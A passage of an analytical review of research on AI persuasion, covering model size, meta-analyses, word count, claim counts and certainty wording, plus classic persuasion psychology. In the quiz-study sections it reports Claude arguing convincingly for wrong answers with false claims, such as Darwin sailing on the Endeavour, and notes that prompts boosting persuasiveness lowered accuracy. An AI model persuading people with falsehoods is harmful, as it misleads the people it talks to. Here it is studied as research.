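The model-size study tested whether more capable models persuade better when message length stays roughly the same. In April and May 2024, Hackenburg and colleagues had 24 models each write three messages on each of ten US policy issues, 720 in all. The models ranged from one with 70 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, whose sizes are unknown. The researchers gave the 22 open models the same extra training in following instructions. They then randomly assigned 25,982 Americans to read an AI message, a human message or nothing.

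Larger models were more persuasive, but with diminishing returns. Impact rose by 1.26 points for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of a model's parameter count, so doubling the parameters would add about 0.9 points, whether from 7 billion to 14 billion or from 35 billion to 70 billion. Some models with 7 to 13 billion parameters did about as well as GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus.

The researchers then looked for what made larger models more persuasive. They scored each message from 0 to 3 on whether it was readable, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. After they adjusted for this score, the link between model size and persuasiveness shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus already had perfect scores, so larger models could not score higher.

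If this interpretation is right, large models beat small ones at 200 words mainly because small ones sometimes wrote nonsense or argued for the wrong side. Hackenburg and colleagues are cautious about it because they randomly assigned neither model size nor the score. A model that stays on topic may also know more or reason better, and adjusting for the score would remove those advantages too.

Word count did not significantly predict which models persuaded more, but the messages were all supposed to be about 200 words long. With so little variation in length, the experiment can't show whether 300 words persuade more than 50. The fixed length may also have contributed to the diminishing returns, because a 200-word argument fits only a few points and leaves little room for the extra facts that some models can supply.

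No model significantly beat the human benchmark, but that benchmark was demanding. It consisted of ten messages, one per issue, that an earlier experiment had found persuasive, whereas the AI messages were not selected this way. Selection may matter, because when Bai and colleagues had people choose the best of five AI messages, the chosen ones moved readers 0.9 points more than unselected ones, though the confidence interval just included zero. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the model-size study, reports that only 5 percent of participants, about 1,300 people, were in the human group. With a group that small, a model could have had a modest lead that was not statistically significant.

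### Meta-analyses

*Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes an early meta-analysis, published by Huang and Wang in 2023, that combined the results of 121 experiments with 53,977 participants in total. According to this description, AI and people had similar effects on perceptions, attitudes and behaviour, but AI was worse at changing people's intentions. Given the meta-analysis's date, most of the experiments must have tested automated systems older than today's chatbots, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

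*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) covers only direct comparisons between language models and people. Across 12 results from seven studies with 17,422 participants, the average difference was a Hedges' g of 0.02 in AI's favour (95 percent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). Hedges' g is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual answers. If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 30, the estimate is a lead of 0.6 points for AI, and the interval runs from about 1.4 points behind to 2.8 ahead.

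That average covers very different experiments. About three-quarters of the variation between results reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. Five of the 12 results came from live conversations and seven from single messages. Two of the seven measured how effective readers thought a message was, not whether it changed their minds.

Hölbling and colleagues recorded length in only three broad categories: under 200 words, 200 to 500 words, and conversation. They did not test whether length explained the results. Such a test could not have accounted for which side wrote more, because each study received one label for both sides. It also could not have separated the effect of length from that of dialogue, because every conversation fell into the same category. They also miscoded the second experiment by Bai and colleagues as under 200 words, when the messages averaged 285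 and 242.

Hölbling and colleagues instead tested whether the results varied with the model, the topic and whether the exchange was interactive. None of these had a significant effect alone. When all three were put into one analysis, interactive exchanges appeared to favour AI, but so did using GPT-3 rather than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. The analysis estimated six coefficients from 12 results, and they warn that it may fit chance patterns.

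### Newer models and longer exchanges

The models in these studies are old. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 date from 2022 or earlier, the newest models in the size study came out in 2024, and none of the single-message results that Hölbling and colleagues collected came from a model newer than the GPT-4 family.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested more recent models, but not at equal length. In August 2025, they compared a campaign video about in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants to chats with Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4. The chats raised the share of participants who supported this policy by 20.3 percentage points, and the video raised it by 13.5. An earlier study in a similar setting, with an older Claude model, found no significant difference between chatbots and campaign advertising.

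This could mean that newer models are more persuasive, but the chats also contained much more text than the video. The chatbot wrote a median of 614 words, while the video lasted 30 to 60 seconds. At 150 spoken words a minute, that is 75 to 150 words, so the chatbot used roughly four to eight times as many. Newer models may also write more. When Chen and colleagues ran a second experiment that November with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, the chatbot's median rose to 757 words, although participants typed a median of 68 words in both experiments. The second experiment had no human comparison.

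### What near-parity at similar lengths can show

If AI's lead comes from writing more, it should shrink when AI can't write much more than people. The single-message results broadly fit this prediction. At similar lengths, AI was as persuasive as ordinary people in 2022, and only slightly more persuasive than consultants on the left-leaning positions. The tie between the length-capped AI and the coached debaters also fits.

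But GPT-3 may have matched people only because it was a weaker persuader than current systems at any length. The capped AI's estimated lead over random laypeople supports this somewhat, because GPT-3 had no clear lead over lay writers even with messages several times as long. If that estimate is right, models may have become more persuasive word for word. Alternatively, ordinary people may do better when they write one message in their own time, with $100 at stake, than when they argue live with a stranger.

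The single-message format also prevents a persuader from answering objections or dropping an argument that isn't working, which AI may be good at. It is unclear how much this matters. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interactive AI messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, while *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found conversations more persuasive than 200-word messages. Even where conversation does better, the reason may be length rather than dialogue, because a persuader who answers objections usually writes more words.

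## Statistical adjustment for words, claims and style

Many studies of AI persuasion let each side write as much as it likes and keep the full text. Researchers can then try to estimate how much of AI's lead came from its extra words. This takes little extra work, and it can cover features that are hard to cap, such as the number of claims in a conversation or how confident the wording is. But it is weaker evidence than an experiment in which researchers set the length, because the persuaders chose how much to write.

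### How mediation analysis works

A mediator is a variable through which a cause produces part of its effect. If AI persuades better partly because it writes more, word count is a mediator. The usual analysis fits two equations to the same participants:

words = constant + a × AI

persuasion = constant + c′ × AI + b × words

Here AI equals 1 for participants who talked to an AI and 0 for those who talked to a person. The number a is how many more words the AI wrote than the human partners did. The number b is how much more persuasion goes with each extra word among participants who had the same kind of partner. Multiplying a by b gives the indirect effect, the part of AI's total lead that seems to run through word count. The direct effect, c′, is the rest of that lead.

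Suppose an AI writes 600 more words than people do and leads them by 8 points. Among participants with the same kind of partner, each extra word is associated with another 0.01 points. The indirect effect through length is 600 × 0.01 = 6 points and the direct effect is the remaining 2, so length appears to account for three-quarters of the lead.

Both a and b are estimates, and the errors in their product don't follow a bell curve, so researchers often use a bootstrap to calculate a confidence interval. A computer draws a new sample from the original participants, allowing repeats, and recalculates the product. It does this perhaps a thousand times, and the middle 95 percent of the results serves as the interval.

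### Why the method needs stronger assumptions than an experiment

Because participants are randomly assigned to an AI or a human partner, a difference in word count between the two groups can be attributed to the kind of partner (path a). The effect of word count on persuasion (path b) could still be confounded, because word counts weren't randomly assigned.

Suppose half the human persuaders in the example know their subject. They write 200 words and persuade 61 percent of their partners, while the rest write 100 words and persuade 60 percent. Suppose also that this difference comes entirely from their knowledge, not the extra words. The researcher will still find that each extra word is associated with a 0.01-point increase in persuasion. Multiplying that by the AI's 600 extra words, the researcher will wrongly attribute six points of persuasion to length.

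The participant also influences how much the persuader writes. Someone who keeps objecting prompts the persuader to write more and is also less likely to be persuaded, which makes b too low. Someone who finds the topic interesting may ask for more and agree more readily, which makes b too high.

A researcher can measure some of these things, such as how much each persuader knew beforehand, and add them to the second equation. Features that the AI changes are harder to deal with. An AI's longer messages also tend to contain more facts, harder vocabulary and more confident phrasing, and random assignment does not separate them. With only word count in the equation, b includes the effect of whatever else comes with the words. If the researcher adds the number of claims, b becomes the effect of extra words that bring no extra claims, which is closer to the effect of padding. Both quantities are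 legitimate, but only the first resembles what happens when an AI is allowed to write more.

The calculation also assumes that every word has the same effect, no matter who writes it or how much the reader has already read. The debater study suggests otherwise, because the AI kept about 70% of its impact when a length cap cut its text to less than a fifth of what it had been.

### Claude against people in a quiz

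In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) applied mediation analysis to an experiment in which length varied freely. The figures here come from the paper's 2026 revision.

In the first of two studies, 888 people took a ten-question quiz with two possible answers to each question. Software assigned them to work alone, to chat with a human persuader, or to chat with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. Some questions tested general knowledge, some paired a real answer with an invented one, and others asked for short-term forecasts, such as whether a stock index would rise. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for either the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they had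 been assigned.

Compliance is the percentage of questions on which the quiz taker chose the persuader's assigned answer. It was 67.52 percent when Claude was the persuader and 59.91 percent when a person was, a lead of 7.61 percentage points for Claude (95 percent confidence interval 4.66 to 10.56). Claude's lead was 10.31 points when arguing for wrong answers and 3.48 points when arguing for right ones. A large lead was less possible for right answers because quiz takers already chose them 85 percent of the time when a person argued for them.

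Claude averaged 69.87 words per chat, compared with 14.18 for people. The number of turns was similar, so the difference came almost entirely from message length. Claude wrote about 31 words per turn and people wrote about 7, despite instructions telling Claude to keep its messages "very concise and straight to the point".

The extra words often added content. On a question about which painting Edvard Munch is famous for, one human persuader wrote only that he knew the artist well and that Munch painted *The Scream*. Claude described the distorted face and the orange sky, said the rival answer wasn't a real painting, and later mentioned an auction price of about 120 million.

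### What the word count explains

Liu and colleagues tested five features of the persuaders' text: word count, emotional tone, and the frequency of hedges (cautious words such as "maybe" and "probably"), boosters (strengthening words such as "very" and "really") and maximizers (extreme words such as "absolutely" and "totally"). They analysed each feature alone and then all five together.

| Feature | Indirect effect alone, in points (95% interval) | Indirect effect beside the other four (95% interval where available) |
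|---|---|---|
| Word count | 6.54 (−0.02 to 12.20) | 4.84 (−1.42 to 10.89) |
| Maximizers | 1.53 (0.77 to 2.77) | 1.41 (0.72 to 2.69) |
| Boosters | 0.05 (−0.77 to 0.94) | 0.30, not significant |
| Hedges | −0.41 (−1.19 to 0.32) | −0.18, not significant |
| Emotional tone | −0.15 (−0.52 to 0.11) | −0.17, not significant |

Over the whole quiz, Claude wrote about 622 more words than a human persuader, and each extra word was associated with about 0.011 points more compliance. Tested on its own, the indirect effect through word count was borderline, with a p-value of 0.037 in a conventional test but a bootstrap interval that just included zero. In the joint analysis, only maximizers had a significant indirect effect.

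Liu and colleagues conclude that verbosity isn't sufficient by itself and that Claude's lead may be related to its willingness to make extremely confident claims. They note that these analyses were exploratory. But the sizes of the estimates suggest putting more emphasis on length. In the joint analysis, the estimate for word count is more than three times the one for maximizers. It isn't statistically significant because it is very uncertain, and its interval is compatible with length explaining none of Claude's lead or all of it.

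The uncertainty arises because Claude and the human persuaders hardly overlapped in how much they wrote. Going by the reported standard error, about four-fifths of the variation in word count was between Claude and people. Only the remaining fifth helps estimate the effect of extra words among quiz takers with the same kind of partner. For maximizers, less than about an eighth of the variation was between the two kinds of persuader, so their effect could be estimated more precisely. Maximizers passed the test because of this precision, which doesn't make them more important than length.

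In the same analysis, Claude's estimated lead over people if it had matched them on all five features is 1.73 points, with a standard error of 3.57. The 95 percent interval runs from about 5 points behind to 9 points ahead, so the estimate rules out very little.

Claude's total lead in the word-count analysis is 8.81 points, rather than 7.61. This matches its lead under an alternative way of scoring the forecasting questions, which Liu and colleagues report as a check on their main result, so they probably used that scoring for the mediation analysis. The path through word count alone would then make up 74 percent of the lead, with the same wide uncertainty.

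### What the certainty words measure

The list of maximizers has only eight words: "absolutely", "completely", "entirely", "extremely", "fully", "perfectly", "totally" and "ultimately". It leaves out "definitely", which Claude uses repeatedly in the sample chats that Liu and colleagues print, so the count misses some obvious expressions of certainty in their data.

The difference in use was also tiny. Claude used about 0.15 more maximizers per 100 words than people did, which is about one extra per quiz, since it wrote roughly 700 words over ten questions. The estimated effect, 1.4 points of compliance, amounts to one changed answer for every seven quiz takers. Maximizers are probably a sign of a generally emphatic style, or of something else about Claude's messages, though one extra "totally" could have this effect by itself. Liu and colleagues accept that maximizers may stand in for features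 they didn't measure.

Claude's confidence also made it less persuasive later in the quiz. Its lead began at about 13 points on the first question and fell by about a point with each question after that, mainly when Claude argued for wrong answers. Quiz takers who had stayed at least 80 percent confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it later complied 60.5 percent of the time, compared with 72.6 percent otherwise. Human persuaders showed no such drop. A mediation analysis averages over the whole quiz, so it will show only the net effect of a style that helps at first but hurts after the quiz taker catches the persuader arguing for a wrong answer.

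### DeepSeek wrote more without a clear lead

The second study used DeepSeek v3 and had no human persuaders, so Liu and colleagues compared the model with the human persuaders from the first study on the two question types that both quizzes included. DeepSeek wrote 51.07 words per chat, 3.6 times as many as people, and its compliance rate was 62.55 percent, compared with 59.34 percent for people. The difference in compliance was not statistically significant overall, although DeepSeek did better than people when arguing for wrong answers.

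Writing several times as much as people did not give DeepSeek a clear lead, but length may still have had an effect. On the same questions, Claude led people by 7.8 points with 56 extra words per chat. If the gain were proportional to the extra words, DeepSeek would have led by about 5.2 points with its 37 extra words. Its observed lead was 3.2 points, with a confidence interval from about −0.3 to 6.7, which includes 5.2, so the result is consistent with a proportional effect of length.

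The DeepSeek result is at least as hard to reconcile with the explanation based on certainty, because DeepSeek used maximizers more often than Claude but was less persuasive. Liu and colleagues suggest that its confident style helped and that other, unmeasured features of its writing held it back. Their mediation analysis does split the result this way, with a gain of 3.24 points through the five features and a direct effect of −4.58. This split deserves little weight, because the same analysis puts DeepSeek's total effect at −0.75 points, almost four points below the 3.2-point lead in the simple comparison, and because quiz takers were not randomly assigned between DeepSeek and people.

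### Counting claims across 19 models

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in 2025, related persuasion to the number of fact-checkable claims rather than the number of words. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers gave the models eight persuasion strategies, which, according to the UK AI Security Institute, included providing information, telling stories and making moral appeals. Language models and professional fact-checkers assessed 466,769 claims from more than 91,000 conversations, about five claims per conversation.

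Models persuaded best under the instructions that led them to make the most claims. The researchers chose the instructions but did not directly set the number of claims. An instruction to rely on facts may also make a model more focused, more serious or more willing to answer an objection directly, and any of these could contribute to the 0.30 points associated with each additional claim in the study.

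The debater study provides a rough test of that figure. The uncapped AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the capped AI about 12. At 0.30 points per claim, the AI should have lost 7.5 points by making 25 fewer claims. It lost 4.2, and some of that may have come from the slower replies. Each later claim probably adds less than the ones before it. Conversations in the *Science* study averaged about five claims, so its estimate is more reliable for the difference between two claims and eight than for the difference between 12 and 37.

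Adjusting for claims also wouldn't show whether the conversations in the *Science* study were more persuasive than its 200-word messages because of information or because of dialogue. In a conversation, the participant's questions partly determine which claims come up. A claim that answers someone's own doubt may persuade them more than the same claim in a prepared message, but a simple count weights both equally.

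Prompts and training that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A model pressed for more facts may run out of sound ones and start to supply doubtful ones. Some of the claims behind AI's lead were false, which makes it harder to attribute that lead to better information.

### False claims can persuade too

In their study of debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated procedure to extract claims from every persuader's messages and check them by web search. They compared the average number of claims with average impact across 13 groups of conversations, made up of the human persuaders and AI variants in the first two studies. A line based on the logarithm of the claim count accounted for 89 percent of the variation in average impact (R² = 0.89). When they counted only accurate claims, the figure fell to 75 percent.

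Accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than all claims did, which suggests that inaccurate claims also persuaded people. If people changed their minds because they learned true things, accurate claims should predict persuasion at least as well. Participants in a typed conversation have little chance to check a statistic, so a false one can also persuade them.

The size of the gap between 89 and 75 percent is uncertain because both figures rest on only 13 points. A standard approximation gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 67 to 97 percent for the first figure and 36 to 92 percent for the second. Both figures come from the same conversations, so the overlapping intervals don't prove that the figures are equal, but the data are too limited to estimate the difference precisely.

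The quiz gives clearer evidence that false claims can persuade, because the persuader's side was random. When Claude argued for wrong answers, it lowered accuracy by 15.1 points compared with working alone. In one chat it said that Darwin sailed on HMS *Endeavour*, that people confuse the ships because he wrote about beagles, and that the *Beagle* was Captain Cook's ship. All three claims are false, but each would add to the claim count because a fact-checker could look it up. A high claim count therefore shows that a persuader supplied a lot of checkable material, but the listener may have learned nothing from it.

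In the debater study, some AI models were more accurate on average than the human groups and others were far less accurate, so an AI can be persuasive without being inaccurate.

### Why a close fit between averages can mislead

An R² of 0.89 here means that claims account for 89% of the variation in average persuasion between groups, not between individual participants. Averaging over hundreds of conversations removes most of the differences between individuals, which are usually much larger than the differences between groups.

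Suppose the groups' average impacts have a standard deviation of 3 points, and individual participants vary around their group's average with a standard deviation of 20. The variance is then 9 between groups and 400 within them. If claims account for 89 percent of the variance between groups and none of the variance within them, they account for 8 out of 409, or about 2 percent, of the variance between individuals. The line through the group averages would still fit closely, but it wouldn't let anyone predict which participants will change their minds, or show that a persuader who adds three more facts to a given conversation will do better.

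The groups also differed in other ways that could produce the same line. Debaters put more effort into preparing than random laypeople and had more money at stake. The uncapped AI wrote more and replied faster than everyone else. Anything that rises from laypeople to debaters to AI will correlate with impact across these groups.

Hackenburg and colleagues report that the fit is about as close among human groups alone (R² = 0.89) and among AI variants alone (R² = 0.90), so the overall pattern isn't just a contrast between two clusters. But the first two studies had only four human groups. If each group contributed one point, an R² of 0.89 would just miss statistical significance at the usual 5 percent level, because a straight line can easily pass close to four points by chance.

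They also analysed individual conversations, predicting each participant's final rating from the logarithm of the claim count and whether the persuader was human. Excluding the capped AI, human persuaders did 0.9 points worse than AI at the same claim count (95 percent interval from 3.0 worse to 1.1 better). The researchers describe this as consistent with claims accounting for much of AI's lead. This is in effect a mediation argument and needs the same assumptions. The interval is also compatible with an AI lead of up to three points that claims don't explain.

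Including the capped AI reversed the sign of the difference, and people did 1.4 points better than AI at the same claim count (interval −0.1 to 3.0). The difference is not quite significant, but the capped AI is the most relevant comparison for a question about length because it is the only version whose messages were about as long as people's.

### Claims per 100 words

The capped AI and the coached debaters wrote similar amounts but made different numbers of claims. Claims per 100 words can be estimated for both from the published figures, though the debaters' claim count has to be inferred from their gain after coaching. They added about 1.6 claims, a 54 percent increase, which implies about 3.0 claims before coaching and 4.6 after. The capped AI's messages averaged 55 words, slightly over the 51-word target.

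| Persuader | Words per message | Turns | Words per conversation | Claims per conversation | Claims per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncapped AI | 294 | 6.5 | 1,911 | 37 | 1.9 |
| Capped AI | 55 | 6.4 | 352 | 12 | 3.4 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 4.7 | 277 | 4.6 | 1.6 |

These figures are rough, since multiplying average message length by average turns gives only an approximate total if longer conversations have shorter messages. With the AI's 51-word target and the 61 words per message implied by the debaters' reported gain in length, the last column would read 3.7 for the capped AI and 1.6 for the debaters, but the ranking would stay the same.

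At its natural length, the AI made only slightly more claims per 100 words than the debaters did, so its advantage in claims came almost entirely from writing more. Under the cap, it wrote 82 percent fewer words but made only 68 percent fewer claims, so its messages became denser. An AI's messages also became denser when Costello and colleagues told it to be brief. A word cap therefore reduces information less than it reduces length.

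### The tie that claims don't predict

The capped AI made about 2.6 times as many claims as the coached debaters, but the two were equally persuasive. If the number of claims determined persuasion, the AI should have been more persuasive.

The capped AI's expected lead depends on how many points each claim adds. If the fall from 37 claims to 12 caused the AI's whole 4.2-point drop under the cap, and each doubling of claims adds the same amount, then a doubling adds about 2.6 points. The capped AI made 12 claims to the debaters' 4.6, so it should lead by about 3.6 points, well above the 1.6 at the top of the confidence interval for its lead. If lost claims caused only half of the drop, the expected lead would be 1.8 points, still slightly outside the interval. At the *Science* study's figure of 0.30 points per claim, the expected lead would be 2.2 points.

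Total length predicts this result better. By the same reasoning, doubling the number of words would add about 1.7 points, so the capped AI, with 352 words to the debaters' 277, would lead by only 0.6, well within the interval. Hackenburg and colleagues found that, across all the groups, the number of claims was more strongly associated with impact than the number of words. But in the one comparison where word counts were nearly equal and claim counts were not, the extra claims made no visible difference.

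One possible reason is that the claim count leaves out much of what debaters argue. A case for keeping the monarchy or legalising assisted suicide can rest on fairness, duty or freedom, and such arguments add nothing to the count. Debaters may also choose their facts better, so that five well-chosen claims persuade as much as 12 general ones. Readers may have trouble absorbing two claims in a 55-word message. People may also respond to something in human writing that the researchers didn't measure. The published results don't favour any of these explanations over the others.

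The coaching result fits the claim-count explanation somewhat better. If each doubling of claims adds 2.6 points, the debaters' 54 percent increase in claims would add about 1.6 points. Their measured improvement is consistent with that but also with no effect, so it is weak evidence either way.

The tie is evidence against treating claims as interchangeable units that explain the difference between AI and people, though AI may still gain from supplying more information. The drop in the AI's own impact under the cap is better evidence that information matters, because it comes from a randomised comparison, but the cap reduced words and speed as well as claims.

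### Conflicting results on certainty

Two studies conflict on whether certainty words explain AI's advantage. In the quiz study, Liu and colleagues found that words of extreme certainty accounted for a significant part of Claude's lead. In the debater study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that such words did not explain why AI out-persuaded people.

Differences between the tasks could account for this. A quiz question has a right answer that the quiz taker often doesn't know and the persuader may know, so the persuader's confidence is useful evidence, or at least seems to be. The question of whether the UK should raise the state pension age has no answer to look up, and participants have reason to suspect that someone who is absolutely certain about it is being partisan. The conversations also differed in length. When a persuader writes seven words a turn, the other person may have little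 to judge besides tone, while a 294-word reply gives them much more.

Both results are correlations between word lists and persuasion, and neither comes from an experiment that varied certainty while holding the rest of the message fixed. A short list can also miss many of the ways people express confidence, as the omission of "definitely" shows. Until someone randomises the wording, it remains plausible that confident style contributes to AI's lead in quizzes, but unsupported that it explains AI's lead on political issues.

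## Experiments on how readers judge longer arguments

An experiment with specially written messages can change the length while keeping the argument the same, which a statistical adjustment cannot do. Social psychologists ran experiments like this, mostly on students, decades before language models existed. In some, longer messages were more persuasive even though their content was no better, and in others the extra material weakened the case. The effect depends largely on how carefully people read and what the added text contains.

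### Three arguments or nine

Petty and Cacioppo (1984), in *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality*, gave students a message arguing for a new exam that everyone would have to pass before graduating. Across eight conditions, the message had three or nine arguments, the arguments were strong or weak, and the exam would start either next year or in ten years, too late to affect the students themselves.

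A Japanese summary of the experiment, *論拠の質と数は区別しよう*, explains that Petty and Cacioppo chose the strong and weak arguments in a pilot test and made sure both kinds were about equally easy to understand. After reading, the students rated the exam on nine-point scales, such as good to bad and wise to foolish.

According to an account from the Rotman School of Management, nine arguments persuaded readers more than three when the exam was ten years away, whether the arguments were strong or weak. When the exam was due next year, nine strong arguments did better than three strong ones, but nine weak arguments did worse than three weak ones. These opposite effects roughly cancel, so a study that mixed strong and weak arguments could wrongly suggest that the number of arguments makes no difference to readers with a personal stake.

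*The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) explains such results with two routes to persuasion. On the central route, people examine the arguments, compare them with what they already know and form an opinion from the resulting thoughts. On the peripheral route, they rely on a simple cue, such as an expert source or a large number of arguments. A personal stake makes people more willing to take the central route, while distraction or lack of knowledge makes them less able to. The routes are two ends of a scale, and cues matter less as readers pay more attention to the arguments.

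The theory also predicts that opinions formed by examining arguments last longer and predict behaviour better. If an AI's long replies persuade mainly because their length makes the case look strong, the part of its advantage that comes from length should fade sooner than the rest.

Other experiments fit the theory less well. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, had people read either two or six arguments from a likable or unlikable writer. Six arguments changed more opinions than two among readers who expected to discuss the topic later. Readers who expected to discuss something else were unaffected by the number of arguments and went by how likable the writer was. They may have ignored the number because it takes some reading to notice, which made likability the easier cue.

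*Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* compared nine arguments with three, all of moderate quality, and found no significant overall effect. But McCormick and McElroy (2009), in *Healthy choices in context*, found that extra arguments made a health message about prevention more effective. The effect may also depend on the subject. Pozharliev (2025), in *How Argument Numerosity Shapes Firm‐Generated Content Effectiveness*, argues that more arguments make a purchase seem less risky when the product is practical, but not when people buy it for pleasure. Evidently, adding arguments does not reliably make a message more persuasive, even to inattentive readers.

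### Adding weak arguments to a strong case

An AI that writes five times as much as a person probably doesn't have five times as many good points. Some of its extra arguments will be weak, and their effect depends on how readers combine them with the strong ones.

The scores in this table are invented. A strong argument is worth 3 points, and a weak one is worth either 1 or −1. Each cell shows the message's total effect before and after the change.

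| How the reader forms an opinion | Three strong become nine strong | Three weak become nine weak | Three strong gain six weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts arguments, 1 point each | 3 → 9 | 3 → 9 | 3 → 9 |
| Adds scores, weak = 1 | 9 → 27 | 3 → 9 | 9 → 15 |
| Adds scores, weak = −1 | 9 → 27 | −3 → −9 | 9 → 3 |
| Averages scores, weak = 1 | 3 → 3 | 1 → 1 | 3 → 1.7 |

An inattentive reader who counts arguments will always find the longer message more persuasive, but a careful reader could find it more or less persuasive. In the 1984 experiment, students who faced the exam the next year found nine strong arguments more persuasive than three strong ones, and nine weak arguments less persuasive than three weak ones. Of the rules in the table, only adding up the arguments' scores, with weak arguments scored below zero, produces that pattern.

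The weak arguments in that experiment apparently turned careful readers against the position being argued, rather than persuading them only a little. *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Preisler, 1985) used similar material in a case against environmental protection. One of its weak arguments was that industrialists oppose environmental controls because the controls reduce their profits. Many readers would take that as a reason to support the controls. *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* makes the related criticism that experiments by Petty, Cacioppo and their associates confuse the strength of an argument with its valence, roughly whether the consequence it describes is good or bad.

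Repeating the experiment doesn't necessarily solve this problem. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) notes that many successful tests of the theory used Petty and Cacioppo's own materials, so any flaw in the original arguments carried over.

This limits what the experiment implies about AI. The seventh-best point in an AI's reply may be minor without being self-defeating. If careful readers give it even a little weight and add it to the rest, it helps slightly. The longer case would do worse only if these readers disliked the weak points or averaged them with the strong ones.

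### The same arguments in twice the words

Wood and colleagues also varied length without changing the number of arguments. They wrote a long and a short version of each argument, averaging about 160 and 80 words. The long versions were wordier and more detailed but contained essentially the same information. People in a pilot test rated the two versions as about equally strong.

The researchers first asked 120 psychology students to list their beliefs about preserving the environment and their actions to preserve it. They then divided the students into three groups by how many items they recalled. One to two weeks later, the students read what they thought was an interview with a biology graduate student who was not strongly in favour of preservation. Each version of the interview gave three arguments, which were either long or short and either strong or weak.

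These are the differences in final opinion on a 15-point scale, calculated from the published group averages. A positive number means the long or strong version was more persuasive.

| What readers could recall about the topic | Long minus short | Strong minus weak |
|---|---|---|
| Little | +1.5 | −0.8 |
| A moderate amount | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| A lot | +0.1 | +1.1 |

Longer arguments were more persuasive to the students who could recall least, and better arguments were more persuasive to those who could recall most. Both differences were statistically significant. But the evidence that length affects the groups differently is weaker than it appears from the table, because each average comes from only 8 to 14 students and the interaction between length and recall was not significant.

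Wood and colleagues suggest that people learn to treat length as a sign of strength because strong cases tend to come with longer and more detailed arguments. If so, relying on length is sometimes reasonable. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, reject the division of persuasion into two routes, and on a view like theirs a long list of reasons can serve as evidence. Writing at length takes a person time and usually some knowledge. An AI can produce hundreds of words in a second whether or not it has a good case, so readers who apply a rule learned from human writing will give its long messages too much credit.

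The students also rated the speaker as slightly more expert when his arguments were long, by about 0.9 points out of 15. But the averages for each group don't support the idea that length persuades by making a speaker seem expert. Length persuaded the students who could recall little, yet they gave almost identical expertise ratings to the long and short versions. Those who could recall a lot rated the speaker 2.2 points more expert when he gave the long version, but it didn't persuade them. These differences between groups may be due to chance.

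Doubling the length did not significantly change how valid the arguments seemed. But in the debater study, the cap made the AI's arguments seem considerably weaker, perhaps because it removed information or because it cut the text so severely.

### When irrelevant material weakens a case

Research on the dilution effect suggests that extra material can also make a good case less convincing. Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley (1981) asked people to predict someone's behaviour from a useful piece of information about them, and found that adding useless details made the predictions less extreme. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* reports that details with no bearing on a product's quality made people judge it less favourably when the other information was good, and less harshly when it was bad. Meyvis (2002) describes how obviously irrelevant information may weaken consumers' belief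 that a product will deliver a benefit.

Under probability theory, irrelevant information should not change a reader's belief. Suppose a reader first thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, then sees evidence that is four times as likely if the claim is true. The odds become 4 to 1, a probability of 80 percent. An irrelevant fact is equally likely either way, so it multiplies the odds by 1 and leaves them unchanged. A reader who instead averages the two pieces of evidence, by taking the square root of 4 × 1, ends up with odds of 2 to 1, or 67 percent.

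Psychologists disagree about whether dilution is such an error:

- *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* attributes it partly to ordinary rules of communication, which lead people to assume that whatever someone tells them is relevant. On this account, dilution should shrink when readers have reason to believe that the extra material is only filler.
- Peters and Rothbart, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, argue that useless details matter when they make a person seem less typical of a category. Details that fit the category can remove the effect or reverse it.
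- Sanborn, Noguchi and colleagues, in *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect*, had people judge how strongly simple visual evidence favoured one answer, and explain the effect by the inferences people draw from the evidence.

A reader might also reasonably infer from a weak point that the writer may have had nothing better to say.

Peters and Rothbart's finding also suggests that the kind of filler matters. An irrelevant fact may make a case look confused if it is off topic, but better researched if it sounds as if it belongs. Language models are good at producing filler that stays on topic, so it may dilute an argument less than the odd details in a psychology experiment.

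In most of this research, people predicted behaviour or judged products, so its relevance to political arguments is less certain. Dilution is most plausible among readers who try to average everything on the page. Extra length is more likely to help when readers don't examine the content and have no easier cue to rely on. Length could have little overall effect on an audience with both kinds of reader.

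The two effects can also occur in the same reader. The Rotman School of Management describes research based on the idea that someone who gives many arguments seems both more expert and more biased, and that these impressions may offset each other. The presenternotes blog post *How Every Extra Argument Raises Your Expertise and Their Guard* covers what appears to be the same research, which involved five experiments with more than 3,000 people. If people suspect an AI of bias less than they suspect a campaigner, extra arguments would help the AI more than the campaigner. The debater study doesn't test this, because participants weren't told which kind of partner they had.

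### Longer explanations of the same AI answer

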